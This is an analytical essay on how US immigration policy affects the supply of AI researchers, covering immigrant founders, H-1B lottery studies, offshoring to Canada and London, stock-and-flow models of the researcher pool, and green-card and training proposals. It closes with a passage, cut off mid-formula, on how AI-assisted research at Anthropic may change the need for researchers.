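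Anderson goes further and argues that America would probably have fewer than half as many of these companies if it had not admitted their immigrant founders. This is hard to believe for some of them. Anthropic, for example, counts as immigrant-founded because Jack Clark, one of its several founders, was born in Britain, but the others might well have started it without him. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX also account for about two-thirds of the $5 trillion that Anderson gives as the combined value of the immigrant-founded companies, so the total depends heavily on how one judges those three.

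The number who came to study is more relevant to future supply. Anderson found that 183 of the 775 companies had a founder who first came to America as an international student. Those founders usually had to get an H-1B or a green card through an employer before starting a company, because the United States has no visa for founders. The House of Representatives voted to create one in 2022, but a senator kept it out of the final law.

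China ranks fourth among the founders' countries of birth, with 41 companies, behind India with 96, Israel with 60 and Britain with 47. That is lower than one might expect, given how many top AI researchers in America come from China. But some Chinese researchers go home to found companies, as Yang Zhilin did, and much of the list is companies outside AI. Among leading AI companies alone, IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* lists nine founders from India and eight from China.

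### Why researchers go where other researchers are

Of the 455 immigrant-founded companies, 243 have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Immigrants founded 69 percent of the billion-dollar start-ups there and 50 percent of those elsewhere in the country. The economist Mark Regets, quoted by Anderson, argues that skilled immigration matters partly because it lets people move to such clusters.

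A cluster gives researchers colleagues to learn from and many possible employers. It also makes working at a start-up less risky, because someone whose start-up fails can find another job without moving. Companies want to be there for the same reasons, and each arrival makes the area slightly more attractive to the next.

Clusters can therefore survive for a long time and then shrink quickly. In a simple example, 100 researchers from one country can each work in America or at home. Each values every nearby colleague at $3,000 a year and living at home at $150,000 a year. If 80 work in America and 20 at home, America offers 60 more colleagues, worth $180,000, so the 80 stay. If visa restrictions reduce the split to 70 and 30, the advantage falls to $120,000 and the 70 would all rather go home. Real researchers differ in what they want and wouldn't all leave at once, but the example shows how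 losing ten people could cause many more to leave.

High turnover at American AI companies does not show that researchers are leaving the United States. 宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, and that the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. Many of those who left Meta presumably joined other American companies. Anthropic's low median mostly reflects growth, since its research staff grew by about 150 percent in a year. Even if nobody had left, about 60 percent of its researchers would have arrived within the past year.

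Clusters also become expensive places to live. IT之家 reports that the average one-bedroom flat in San Francisco rents for $4,400 a month, up more than 25 percent in a year. A year's rent is about 15 percent of a $350,000 salary before tax, but 81 percent of the $65,000 that a postdoctoral researcher might earn.

### Limits to the attraction

Very few people earn the highest American pay, and Chinese companies are closing the gap for everyone else. Wallstreetcn reports that an ordinary AI researcher at a large Chinese technology company now expects at least 2 million yuan (nearly $300,000) a year, up from 1 million the year before. That is well above the range Epoch AI gave for DeepSeek and close to junior pay at OpenAI. Top new graduates can get 5 million yuan or more, although each company hires only a few dozen people at that level. These figures come from recruiters and employees, who may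 remember the best offers most clearly.

If the graduate in the first table could earn $300,000 in China, the gain from moving would fall to $20,000, and even the old 5 percent visa risk would cancel it.

Money also can't buy a faster place in the green-card queue, which depends on country of birth. Anthropic listed immigration policy as a hiring risk when it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). It also warned that the government could single out its employees' visas because of the company's political positions (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Such filings list almost every conceivable risk, so the warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers take the possibility seriously but doesn't show how likely it is. The government approved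 H-1B visas for 219 Anthropic workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure excludes foreign staff on OPT or an O-1A.

A fall in investment would weaken the attraction more suddenly. 宁 expects pay to adjust if spending on data centres starts to shrink while companies run short of cash and find it harder to borrow, and notes that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its business generates. AI companies have also made commitments they can meet only if they keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic was generating cash in the first half of 2026, but if sales disappointed, it might find it easier to cut hiring than to escape those contracts.

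Foreign researchers would suffer most in a slump because losing a job can mean losing the right to stay. Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period for laid-off workers. If that happened during a slump, researchers who wanted to stay might have to leave before finding another job. Some would probably not come back when investment recovered.

### Whether capital draws talent or follows it

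Anderson lists Safe Superintelligence, an AI company co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as having 20 employees and a value of $32 billion, or $1.6 billion per employee. Investors were paying for the people. Similarly, a group of researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and most of its funding came later.

Meta already had money and computing power, and it offered researchers huge sums to join. The pay helped it assemble a team of well-known scientists, but one set of figures implies that Meta lost as many research scientists as it hired over a year, leaving the total no larger.

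The national figures also suggest that capital alone isn't enough to maintain the American share of top-tier researchers. American companies have raised and spent vast sums since 2022, yet that share fell from 46 to 34 percent by 2025. It might have fallen further without the money, and NeurIPS counts miss people at frontier labs who no longer publish. But if investment were the main influence on where researchers work, the share would probably have held up better.

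Researchers and investment probably attract each other. A few exceptional researchers attract investors, whose money then pays for the computing power and salaries that bring in hundreds more. If so, the United States could lose more than one researcher by turning away a student, because a few students go on to found the companies that attract other researchers. American investors can also follow researchers abroad. OpenAI has its largest foreign research centre in London, close to Google DeepMind and within reach of graduates from Cambridge.

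## What happens when researchers are refused entry

An AI company that can't bring a researcher to California may hire the same person in London. The researcher may instead join another employer in Canada, or stay at home and achieve less than they would have in America. The American job may go to an American or stay unfilled. Economists have studied each of these outcomes, though none of the studies below is specific to AI researchers.

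In many of the studies, a refusal is an H-1B petition that failed because the visas ran out. In years with a lottery, chance decided which companies lost, so economists can compare them with the companies that won. Otherwise they would have to compare companies that use the visa with companies that don't, which differ in many other ways.

### When the job moves abroad

Glennon (2019), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used confidential government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals to test whether they hired abroad when they couldn't get visas. In 2004 the yearly H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies had never used up the higher cap, so the cut created a new shortage, but only for companies that relied on the visa. After the change, employment at the heaviest users' foreign offices grew 27 percent more than at the foreign offices of companies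 that hadn't applied for the visa.

Before 2004, foreign employment had followed similar paths at companies that relied heavily on H-1B visas and at those that didn't, and the difference appeared only in 2005. This makes it less likely that the heavy users would have expanded abroad anyway, though many were technology companies and India's software industry was booming. Glennon also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, and found that companies that lost more visas by chance, relative to their size, went on to hire more people abroad.

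In the latest version of the study, Glennon estimates that the average multinational hires 0.4 people abroad for every visa refused, and that the most globalised companies hire 0.9. One of those highly globalised companies would therefore hire about 90 people abroad if it were refused 100 visas, though not necessarily the people who were refused. In an earlier version, Glennon put the average at 0.3 and described it as a likely lower bound, partly because it left out offices in countries where the company had never operated.

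Most of the growth was in Canada, India and China. India and China have many engineers, while Canada is close to American headquarters and makes it easier to bring in skilled workers from abroad. Microsoft opened a research and development centre in Vancouver in 2007, when it was complaining about American visa limits. In a 2019 industry survey that Glennon cites, 38 percent of companies were thinking of expanding to Canada because of its immigration policy, and 21 percent already had an office there.

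Frontier labs resemble the companies that responded most strongly. They spend heavily on research, their staff can run experiments in distant data centres, and the largest already have offices abroad. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it in London, also employs AI researchers in Zurich, Toronto, Montreal, Bengaluru and Singapore. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three senior researchers from Google DeepMind to open an office in Zurich. Some other foreign offices, such as OpenAI's in Singapore and Anthropic's in Bengaluru, exist largely to serve customers.

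These offices are weak evidence that visa limits moved work abroad. DeepMind was a British company before Google bought it, and companies go to Zurich partly because good researchers already live there and don't want to leave. If visas were the main reason, the offices should grow fastest after a new restriction or a visa lottery that turns away many applicants, and many of their staff should be people the companies first tried to bring to America. The companies could check this in their own records, but they don't publish them.

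An employer with a foreign office can also bring a refused researcher to the United States later. Someone who loses the lottery in March could work in London for a year and then move to California on an L-1 transfer visa. That person would appear in Glennon's figures as a foreign hire in the meantime, even though the United States would lose only a year or two of their work.

Start-ups rarely have a foreign office where they can employ a researcher who is refused entry. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) found that only 11 percent of the companies in the visa lotteries it studied were multinationals. A ten-person AI company can try to employ the researcher remotely, but it would have to deal with foreign tax and employment law for one person.

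### Whether American owners keep the benefit

Suppose a researcher is worth $3 million a year to an American lab and earns $1 million. If the researcher works for the lab in London instead of California, the lab still makes $2 million a year from the work. But Britain now collects the income tax, and the researcher spends most of the salary there. The American government loses several hundred thousand dollars a year in tax revenue, while American shareholders lose little.

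This assumes the researcher is equally productive in London. That may be too optimistic for work on the largest models, where people learn unpublished know-how from colleagues in the same building. A lab might also keep its most urgent or secret projects at headquarters, leaving staff abroad with less important work. For both reasons, frontier labs may replace fewer refused researchers than the figure of 0.9 suggests.

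American owners find it harder to keep the benefits that a researcher's work brings to other people. Glennon cites earlier research showing that the gains from new ideas go mainly to people nearby. A researcher in London would mostly help people in London, some of whom would later work for British companies or start their own.

American companies can still lose researchers to one another abroad. All three researchers who opened OpenAI's Zurich office had left for Meta by the following summer, so they still worked for an American company. As long as American companies pay much more than local ones, they will probably keep, as a group, many of the researchers they hire in Europe, though Europe will collect the taxes and gain more of the new start-ups.

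### When the researcher goes to a third country

A refused researcher can also move to another rich country and work for a different employer. *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy* (Brinatti and Guo, 2023) measures how many skilled workers applied to Canada after the first Trump administration made the H-1B harder to get in 2017 by interpreting existing law more strictly. Officials refused about 6 percent of petitions in 2016 and 16 percent in 2018, and by the end of 2018 approvals were 140,000 below their earlier trend.

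Some of the people affected already lived in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025), officials stopped giving weight to earlier approvals when workers applied to extend their stay. They also stopped assuming that an entry-level programming job was specialised enough for an H-1B visa.

The changes raised H-1B refusal rates far more for some groups than for others, because nationalities differ in the kinds of jobs they apply for. Brinatti and Guo compared how applications to Canada changed among groups with large and small increases in refusals. A rise of 10 percentage points in a group's refusal rate led to about 30 percent more applications from that group for Canadian permanent residence. They calculate that this is roughly one extra application for every four H-1B visas lost.

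At that rate, the 140,000 missing approvals would have produced about 35,000 applications. Canada admitted about 76,000 more skilled immigrants in 2018 and 2019 than its earlier trend implied. One application can cover a whole family, so the gap between the two numbers may be smaller than it looks. But Canada was also trying to attract skilled workers at the time, and some of these immigrants might have come whatever the United States did.

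The study doesn't trace the other three in four cases. Some of those people probably stayed in the United States another way, and others probably went home or chose a country other than Canada. If all the extra applicants to Canada actually moved, one in four is therefore the minimum share who moved to any third country.

The Canadian companies most exposed to the inflow of immigrants hired about 0.5 extra Canadian-born workers for each new immigrant. Their sales also rose, with exports accounting for around 40 percent of the increase. However, average earnings at these companies fell, including those of Canadian-born staff.

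Brinatti and Guo used an economic model to estimate how the refusals affected Americans. In industries such as software, American computer scientists gained about 0.7 percent in living standards because they faced less competition for jobs, while less-skilled workers lost about 0.3 percent. The computer scientists' gains would have been up to 25 percent larger without international trade, because some of the refused workers helped Canadian companies compete with American ones. AI may be an extreme case, since a company in Toronto can sell access to a new model in California the day it comes out.

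The ratio of one in four could be too low for AI researchers, because most of the people in the study were ordinary programmers, and a researcher with papers at NeurIPS can expect offers from several countries. It could also be too high, because a Chinese researcher refused today has much better options at home than most of the people refused in 2017 had. In 2017 Canada also set no limit on the number of highly educated applicants it would accept if they spoke English or French and had a job offer, according to the Congressional Research Service. Canada has since cut its overall immigration targets, though it still recruits researchers.

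There is less evidence about where people have gone since 2025. *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that technology workers are finding well-paid jobs in countries with more stable immigration laws, but news reports can't show how common this is. Many American universities said in autumn 2026 that students were choosing other countries, but their answers don't separate people who were refused from people who never applied. The small rise in Chinese-origin researchers working in third countries mostly came before the new restrictions.

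Interest in moving is also a poor measure of how many people move. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people with H-1B visas, and applicants claimed them all within two days. Many may have wanted a permit only as insurance against losing their American jobs.

The American government could find out fairly easily what happens to researchers who are refused entry, since it knows who won and lost each H-1B lottery. Economists could look up the AI researchers from a lottery two years later and compare where the winners and losers were working. Because chance decides much of the outcome, the comparison would need to adjust only for wage level and American degrees, which now affect the odds of winning.

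### What the move does to their research

Researchers refused entry may produce less elsewhere than they would have in America. Simply comparing migrants with people who stayed at home can't prove this, because the best researchers may also be the most likely to move. Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith (2021) reduced this problem in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* by following medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Medallists with the same score had shown similar ability before choosing where to work.

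Olympiad medallists who moved to the United States became up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after allowing for their ability as teenagers. Some of this gap would probably exist wherever they lived, because American universities choose among applicants with similar scores by looking for qualities the scores miss, such as persistence and good taste in problems. Being refused entry therefore probably reduces someone's output by less than the full gap.

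The IMF (2021) describes related work which found that contestants born in low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than equally talented contestants from high-income countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations.

Visas are only one of the barriers. Agarwal and colleagues found that 66 percent of contestants from developing countries wanted to study in the United States, but only 25 percent did. They estimate that helping such students pay for their studies could raise the scientific output of future contestants worldwide by 42 percent. The estimate assumes that researchers in the United States are more productive mostly because they work there. If American universities simply chose better researchers, the estimate is too high.

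Scholarship rules allow a cleaner test of how having to leave affects a scientist's research. Kahn and MacGarvie, whose 2016 study Glennon cites, compared two similar groups of foreign scientists who had earned doctorates in the United States. One group had to go home under the terms of their Fulbright scholarships, and the other was free to stay. Having to leave reduced the influence of later research by scientists from poorer countries, but scientists from rich countries did about as well outside the United States as in it.

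These results suggest that the loss depends on what the researcher goes back to. A refused student who joins a good AI laboratory in Beijing or Zurich today may lose much less than a scientist who returned to a poor country in the 1990s. But AI researchers need computing power, while mathematicians need little equipment, so someone who studies how very large models behave might lose more from a refusal than a mathematician would. An AI researcher who works on theory might lose very little.

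Refusals can also hurt the people a migrant would have left behind. Marta Prato's *The Global Race for Talent* follows inventors who moved between the United States and Europe. After moving, they filed about a third more patents a year, and their former collaborators at home filed about a sixth more, probably because migrants keep in touch and pass on what they learn. This exchange may be weaker between the United States and China, whose governments have made it riskier for AI researchers to work together.

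Prato's estimates are less reliable than those from a lottery because inventors choose when to move. Someone whose work is suddenly going well may get an offer from abroad, but would have patented more even without moving. The same success could also help their collaborators.

### The quotas of the 1920s

In the 1920s the United States set quotas to limit immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) reports that the quotas exempted scientists and students but still discouraged scientists from these regions from studying and working in the country. Marginal Revolution's *The Scientific Cost of Immigrant Quotas* (2021) quotes an earlier version of the study, which estimated that American science lost 1,165 of these scientists between 1925 and 1955, or about 38 a year. The estimate includes 553 in the physical sciences.

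The study measured the effect on invention by comparing patenting in the fields where Eastern and Southern European immigrants had worked before the quotas with patenting in other fields. The immigrants' fields produced substantially less innovation, according to a Washington Post summary quoted by NYU Stern. The main reason was that native-born scientists in those fields became less inventive.

The missing scientists equal about 1.5 percent of the roughly 80,000 scientists in the data, which seems small for such a large effect. To have caused it, they must have been concentrated in a few fields, or have helped their colleagues a great deal, or both. The other fields may also have been growing faster for unrelated reasons. For example, if radio happened to boom in the 1930s and few of the immigrants had worked on it, their own fields would look worse by comparison.

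The exemption for scientists is the part of this history most relevant to AI. Politicians aimed the quotas at low-skilled workers, just as the Trump administration mainly aimed its H-1B fee at companies that replace Americans with cheaper staff. An exemption doesn't help much if scientists can't bring their relatives, or if they conclude that the country doesn't want people like them. Flynn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Chinese students.

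### Whether Americans take the place

The quotas seem to have harmed American scientists, but an inflow of foreign scientists can also harm some Americans. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the West. Soviet mathematics had developed largely in isolation, so it was strong in some subjects and weak in others. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans working on subjects where the Soviets were strong with those working on others.

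American mathematicians who faced more competition from Soviet émigrés published less and were less likely to write very influential papers. More of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that total output grew much.

A fixed number of jobs can explain this. Suppose universities have 100 posts in mathematics, all held by Americans, and 20 stronger mathematicians arrive from abroad. If the number of posts doesn't change, 20 Americans lose theirs. Refusing entry to the foreigners would protect those 20 Americans, and mathematics would lose only the difference in quality between the two groups. If universities could create 20 more posts, nobody would have to leave.

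The two cases also differ in who arrived and how quickly. The Soviet mathematicians were mostly experienced researchers who arrived within a few years and immediately competed for senior jobs. The scientists who didn't come because of the quotas would have arrived over three decades, many as students. The quota study also measured inventions, for which demand could grow. A foreign student starting an AI doctorate seems closer to the quota case, while a professor recruited from abroad seems closer to the Soviet one.

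### Two studies of the H-1B lottery

The lotteries are a more direct test of whether foreign workers replace Americans, but two careful studies reach different conclusions. Doran and colleagues matched lottery records to companies' tax returns. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) uses a later lottery and census data that include workers' countries of birth.

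| | Doran and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 2005 and 2006 | 2007 |
| Petitions in the lottery | Those that arrived on the day the places ran out | Those that arrived in the first two days |
| Companies | 2,750 | About 20,000 |
| Change in a company's total staff for each extra visa | −0.5 | +0.83 |

In the first study, each extra H-1B worker displaced about 1.5 others, so the company became slightly smaller. In the second, companies that won the visa lottery grew. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) notes that the studies agree on an important point, since the workers displaced in the first were mainly other immigrants and the second found no overall job loss for native-born workers.

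The studies most likely disagree because many companies in the first one already had most of the foreign workers they wanted. In 2005 the government accepted petitions for months before the places ran out. Mahajan and colleagues calculate that 63 percent of the companies in that year's main lottery had already obtained at least one H-1B worker that season, and that the average was nearly 19. In 2007 every petition for an ordinary place went into the lottery, so a company could easily end up with none.

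Losing the visa lottery can hurt a small company more than a large one. A company with 19 foreign programmers that can't hire a twentieth can give the work to someone else, perhaps an immigrant with a green card. A company with eight employees that can't hire the one specialist it wants may have to abandon a product. In the 2007 lottery, companies with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker for each visa they won. Companies that won all the visas they sought were 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than those that won none.

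The quality of the data may explain part of the difference. The government kept no record of who lost the 2007 lottery, so Mahajan and colleagues had to infer it from forms that employers file at an earlier stage. Doran and colleagues found about 1.6 of these forms for every petition, which could bias the results if the companies that didn't petition were unusual. When Doran and colleagues studied the 2007 lottery, they found that each visa raised total employment by 0.36 workers, which is between the two main estimates.

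Mahajan and colleagues checked their result with the 2020 lotteries, for which the government did record the losers. Winning companies again grew and were more likely to survive, with no sign that they replaced native-born workers, so poor data are unlikely to explain the whole result for 2007. The first study has a different weakness. Nearly every company lost the main lottery in 2005 and nearly every company won in 2006, so luck made a difference in few cases.

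Some American employees can be worse off even when their company grows. After a company won in the 2007 visa lottery, young native-born graduates who had worked there for at least three years earned 5 percent less and were 3.6 percent more likely to leave. Young graduates who had joined more recently earned 4 to 5 percent more. At an AI company, the Americans who lose the most might therefore be researchers a few years out of university whose skills closely match the new arrival's.

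Both studies cover only companies that entered the lottery. If a losing company shrinks and its staff find equally good jobs elsewhere, the company is worse off but the country may not be. If a winning company takes customers from a rival, the results don't include the rival's losses.

### What the lotteries imply for AI research

The typical H-1B worker in these studies was not a researcher. Doran and colleagues found that the largest group worked in systems analysis and programming, and that their salaries were closer to those of computer support staff than to those of software engineers. The finding that extra visas had no clear effect on patents is therefore weak evidence about the effect of admitting a new PhD who designs training methods. Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, notes that later lottery studies have conflicting results on innovation.

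Borjas also finds that H-1B workers earn about 15 percent less than comparable Americans, and estimates that a fee on every new hire would make the H-1B workforce more skilled. If so, a fee will mostly keep out people like the programmers in the lottery studies, many of whom Americans could replace. A lottery also keeps out exceptional people, whom the company may be unable to replace.

Frontier labs look more like the companies that expanded most after winning the 2007 lottery. Mahajan and colleagues found that these companies had high wages and high revenue per worker, and that they hired more native-born workers too. A lab whose research staff more than doubles in a year has little reason to dismiss an American when a foreigner arrives. If the foreigner is refused entry, the lab will probably leave the post empty for longer or fill it abroad, since it was already trying to hire every American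 it considered good enough.

Limited computing power could mean that refusing one researcher opens a post for another, who might be American. If a lab has only enough computing power for 200 researchers to run useful experiments, it has a roughly fixed number of posts, however much money it has. This matters most if people can't do useful research without large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether they can.

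When hiring professors, universities are closer to the case of the Soviet mathematicians. A department with one post in machine learning will usually fill it even if its first choice can't get a visa, and the second choice may well be American. The department loses the difference in ability between the two candidates, which could be small or very large.

Doctoral places are harder to fill with Americans, who make up about a third of graduate students in AI-related subjects. In a department with 67 foreign students and 33 Americans, a 15 percent fall in foreign students would leave ten empty places, and the department would need 30 percent more Americans to fill them. It would have to admit Americans it used to reject, or persuade graduates to give up several years of salary at a technology company.

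## How fast a smaller inflow would shrink the American pool

A country's stock of foreign-origin researchers changes each year by the number who arrive minus the number who leave:

*S*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) · *S*(*t*) + *I*

*S*(*t*) is the stock in year *t*, and *I* is the yearly inflow. The exit rate *d* is the share of researchers who go abroad, retire or give up research each year. The stock stops changing when exits equal arrivals (*d* · *S* = *I*), so its long-run level is *I*/*d*.

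Suppose the United States has 10,000 of these researchers, and each year 5 percent leave and 1,000 arrive. The stock grows by 500 in the first year, then more slowly as exits rise, towards a long-run level of 20,000. If arrivals instead fall to 500 a year, they replace the people who leave, and the stock stays at 10,000.

| Years after the cut | Stock with 1,000 arrivals | Stock with 500 arrivals | Gap |
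|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 3 | 11,430 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 10 | 14,010 | 10,000 | 29% |
| 20 | 16,420 | 10,000 | 39% |
| Long run | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The full effect takes longer when the exit rate is lower. With exits of 5 percent a year, the stock takes about 13 years to move halfway to its long-run level. At the 2.3 percent measured among Chinese-origin researchers, it would take about 30 years.

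### Why head counts react late

In this example, halving arrivals never reduces the head count. The loss is relative to the larger pool that would otherwise have existed, which nobody can count. Even an actual fall of 5 percent in the head count would be hard to detect, because it would lower a national share of 46 percent by about two points, which is within the margin of error of a sample as small as MacroPolo's in 2019.

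Growth in the field also makes the loss harder to see. Rough estimates from NeurIPS data suggest that the number of foreign-origin researchers in America grew by about half between 2022 and 2025. If that growth would otherwise have continued, and 2.3 percent of these researchers left the pool each year, halving arrivals would make their number 19 percent smaller after three years than it would have been. Their number would still have grown by 22 percent, to a record high.

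Most arrivals are also students, who need about five years to finish a doctorate. If the pool includes only people who have finished, halving the number of new students has no effect for five years, and the gap after ten years is 16 percent instead of 29.

Visa applications and new enrolments react first, usually within a year, and enrolments have already fallen sharply. The earliest sign that researchers may leave is that more of them look for jobs abroad. The Nation (2025) cites data from the journal *Nature* showing that more scientists based in the United States were looking for work in Canada (up 41 percent), Europe (32 percent) and China (20 percent). These figures cover all sciences, and many people who look at foreign jobs never move.

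A better early measure for AI would be the number of foreign-origin researchers who publish from an American institution for the first time. That number would drop soon after smaller classes of doctoral students began to publish, while the total would have hardly changed.

### When exits matter more than arrivals

The next table shows the stock after ten years at different exit rates, again starting from 10,000.

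| Yearly exit rate | 1,000 arrivals a year | 500 arrivals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 16,950 | 12,440 |
| 5% | 14,010 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,740 |
| 15% | 7,320 | 4,650 |

Doubling the exit rate from 5 to 10 percent eventually shrinks the stock as much as halving arrivals would, but it does so sooner. A professor who leaves is lost immediately, while a student who never came would have taken years to finish a doctorate. After ten years, the stock is 29 percent smaller if the exit rate doubles and 16 percent smaller if the number of new doctoral students halves.

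At the measured exit rate of 2.3 percent, though, arrivals matter more. Doubling that rate reduces the number of researchers after ten years by 15 percent, while halving arrivals reduces it by 27 percent if the delay is ignored. Exits would become the larger danger only if they rose to several times their current rate, perhaps because of a slump in AI investment or a sudden change in the rules for people already in the country.

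The equation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) finds that about 10 percent of people with American science and engineering doctorates have left the country after 5 years, 20 percent after 10, and 25 percent after 15. That is a little over 2 percent a year for the first decade and about 1.3 percent a year for the next five. The figures include American citizens, so the rates for foreigners are probably higher. If AI researchers follow the same pattern, measures to keep them will do the most good in the first ten years after the doctorate.

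### Policies that act on arrivals

The current US government wants a smaller inflow. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) quotes the director of USCIS as saying that the agency should make it "abundantly difficult" for foreign students to expect to stay and work. Higher fees and limits on student visas both reduce the inflow, *I*.

*AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, instead proposes easing entry through a special H-1B category for AI researchers with at least a master's degree. If Congress exempted the category from the yearly cap, these researchers would no longer need to win the lottery. The cost to the government would be small, about $207 million a year if 2,000 people used the category annually and didn't pay the proposed H-1B charge of $103,265.

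The main objection to admitting foreign researchers is that they would take jobs from Americans. ITIF replies that there won't be enough Americans to fill the jobs, citing a forecast by the consultancy Bain of 1.3 million AI jobs by 2027 and only 645,000 people to do them. This is a weak argument for admitting researchers, since most of those jobs involve applying AI, and the shortage may shrink if AI does more of the work. A category for people with doctorates would be easier to defend because they are fewer and harder to replace, though the lottery studies differ on how often foreign workers displace others.

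ITIF accepts that some foreign researchers have stolen technology, but it prefers better security to keeping researchers out. That makes sense for company secrets, because companies can restrict who sees them. Security is harder to improve in a university laboratory, where students learn by working openly with everyone else.

A more modest proposal from CSET is to write OPT into law. This would admit nobody new, but it would stop an administration from abolishing the programme by regulation, so students could plan further ahead. Critics of OPT would object that the law would also make a programme with known fraud harder to change.

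### Policies that act on exits

Green cards mainly affect *d*, because people with permanent residence can lose a job without losing the right to stay. NAFSA's *America is Losing International Student Talent* (2026), a brief from an association of international educators, supports the Keep STEM Talent Act. Under the bill, the yearly limits on green cards would not apply to people with advanced science and technology degrees from American universities. IFP names growing green-card waits as one of the two main threats to America's ability to keep AI talent.

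One objection to the exemption is that universities could sell short master's courses as a route to a green card. About 44,000 foreigners earn AI-related master's degrees each year. If 70 percent of them stayed and each brought one relative, they would need about 62,000 green cards a year, compared with the 140,000 or so now available for all employment categories. If the exemption covered only the 3,000 or so foreigners who earn AI doctorates, and 80 percent stayed with one relative each, they would need fewer than 5,000. The exemption would still cover most of the people likely to become top researchers.

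Green cards for foreign researchers could help or hurt American workers. Green-card holders compete for more jobs, but they are harder to underpay because they can leave an employer more easily. Critics can argue that permanent residence gives a possible spy more freedom. Refusing it also harms security if the researcher then joins a foreign competitor, although CSET found that most foreign AI PhDs who left the United States went to allied countries and fewer than 20 percent went to China.

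Green cards may enlarge the pool less than supporters expect. Halving an annual exit rate of 2.3 percent would raise the number of researchers in the country after ten years by only 9 percent, and Indian graduates have stayed at very high rates despite facing the longest green card queue. Green cards may help more by letting researchers found companies, or by persuading more students to come, which would raise the inflow, *I*.

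### Training more Americans

Americans who finish doctorates are a separate inflow, *J*, so the equation for the whole pool becomes *S*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) · *S*(*t*) + *I* + *J*. ITIF wants Congress to pay for five-year National Science Foundation grants to leading AI professors, partly because many academics have moved to companies. Sheehan and Zhuang also call for more investment in high schools. A 16-year-old who benefited from that investment in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2038.

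This raises no immigration or security objection, but it costs public money. At $90,000 a year per student, supporting 500 extra Americans in each entering class would cost $225 million a year once all five classes were full. If only one in three became a top researcher, adding 500 top researchers a year would cost $675 million a year. The country can afford that, since its companies spend far more on AI, but universities may not find enough American candidates. Grants to professors might also go largely to foreign students unless Congress reserved some of the money for Americans.

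The table compares the timing of these policies, starting from the weaker case with 500 arrivals and 5 percent exits. It generously assumes that every extra student finishes in five years, stays and becomes a top researcher.

| Change | Stock after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exit rate halved to 2.5% | 11,190 | 12,240 | 13,970 |
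| 500 more doctoral students start each year | 10,000 | 12,260 | 15,370 |

The extra students could be American or foreign. Reducing departures would enlarge the pool sooner, but adding students would enlarge it more in the long run. A president who wanted results within one term would have reason to start with green cards, even if student visas mattered more to the country.

### Whether AI reduces the need for researchers

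All of these calculations assume that researchers' work will stay the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the work.

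According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic was using its own product to assess itself. None of the work was fully autonomous.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the index weights each category by the staff time spent on it, so people were still putting time into the work that Claude led. The 26 percent therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

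There is better evidence that AI has made research faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

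A lab that works twice as fast could keep its old pace with fewer people. But if some tasks still need people, those tasks become the bottleneck, and anyone who can do them becomes more valuable. Tadepalli's model includes both possibilities. Research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. Output is

*R* = [α^(1/σ) · *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

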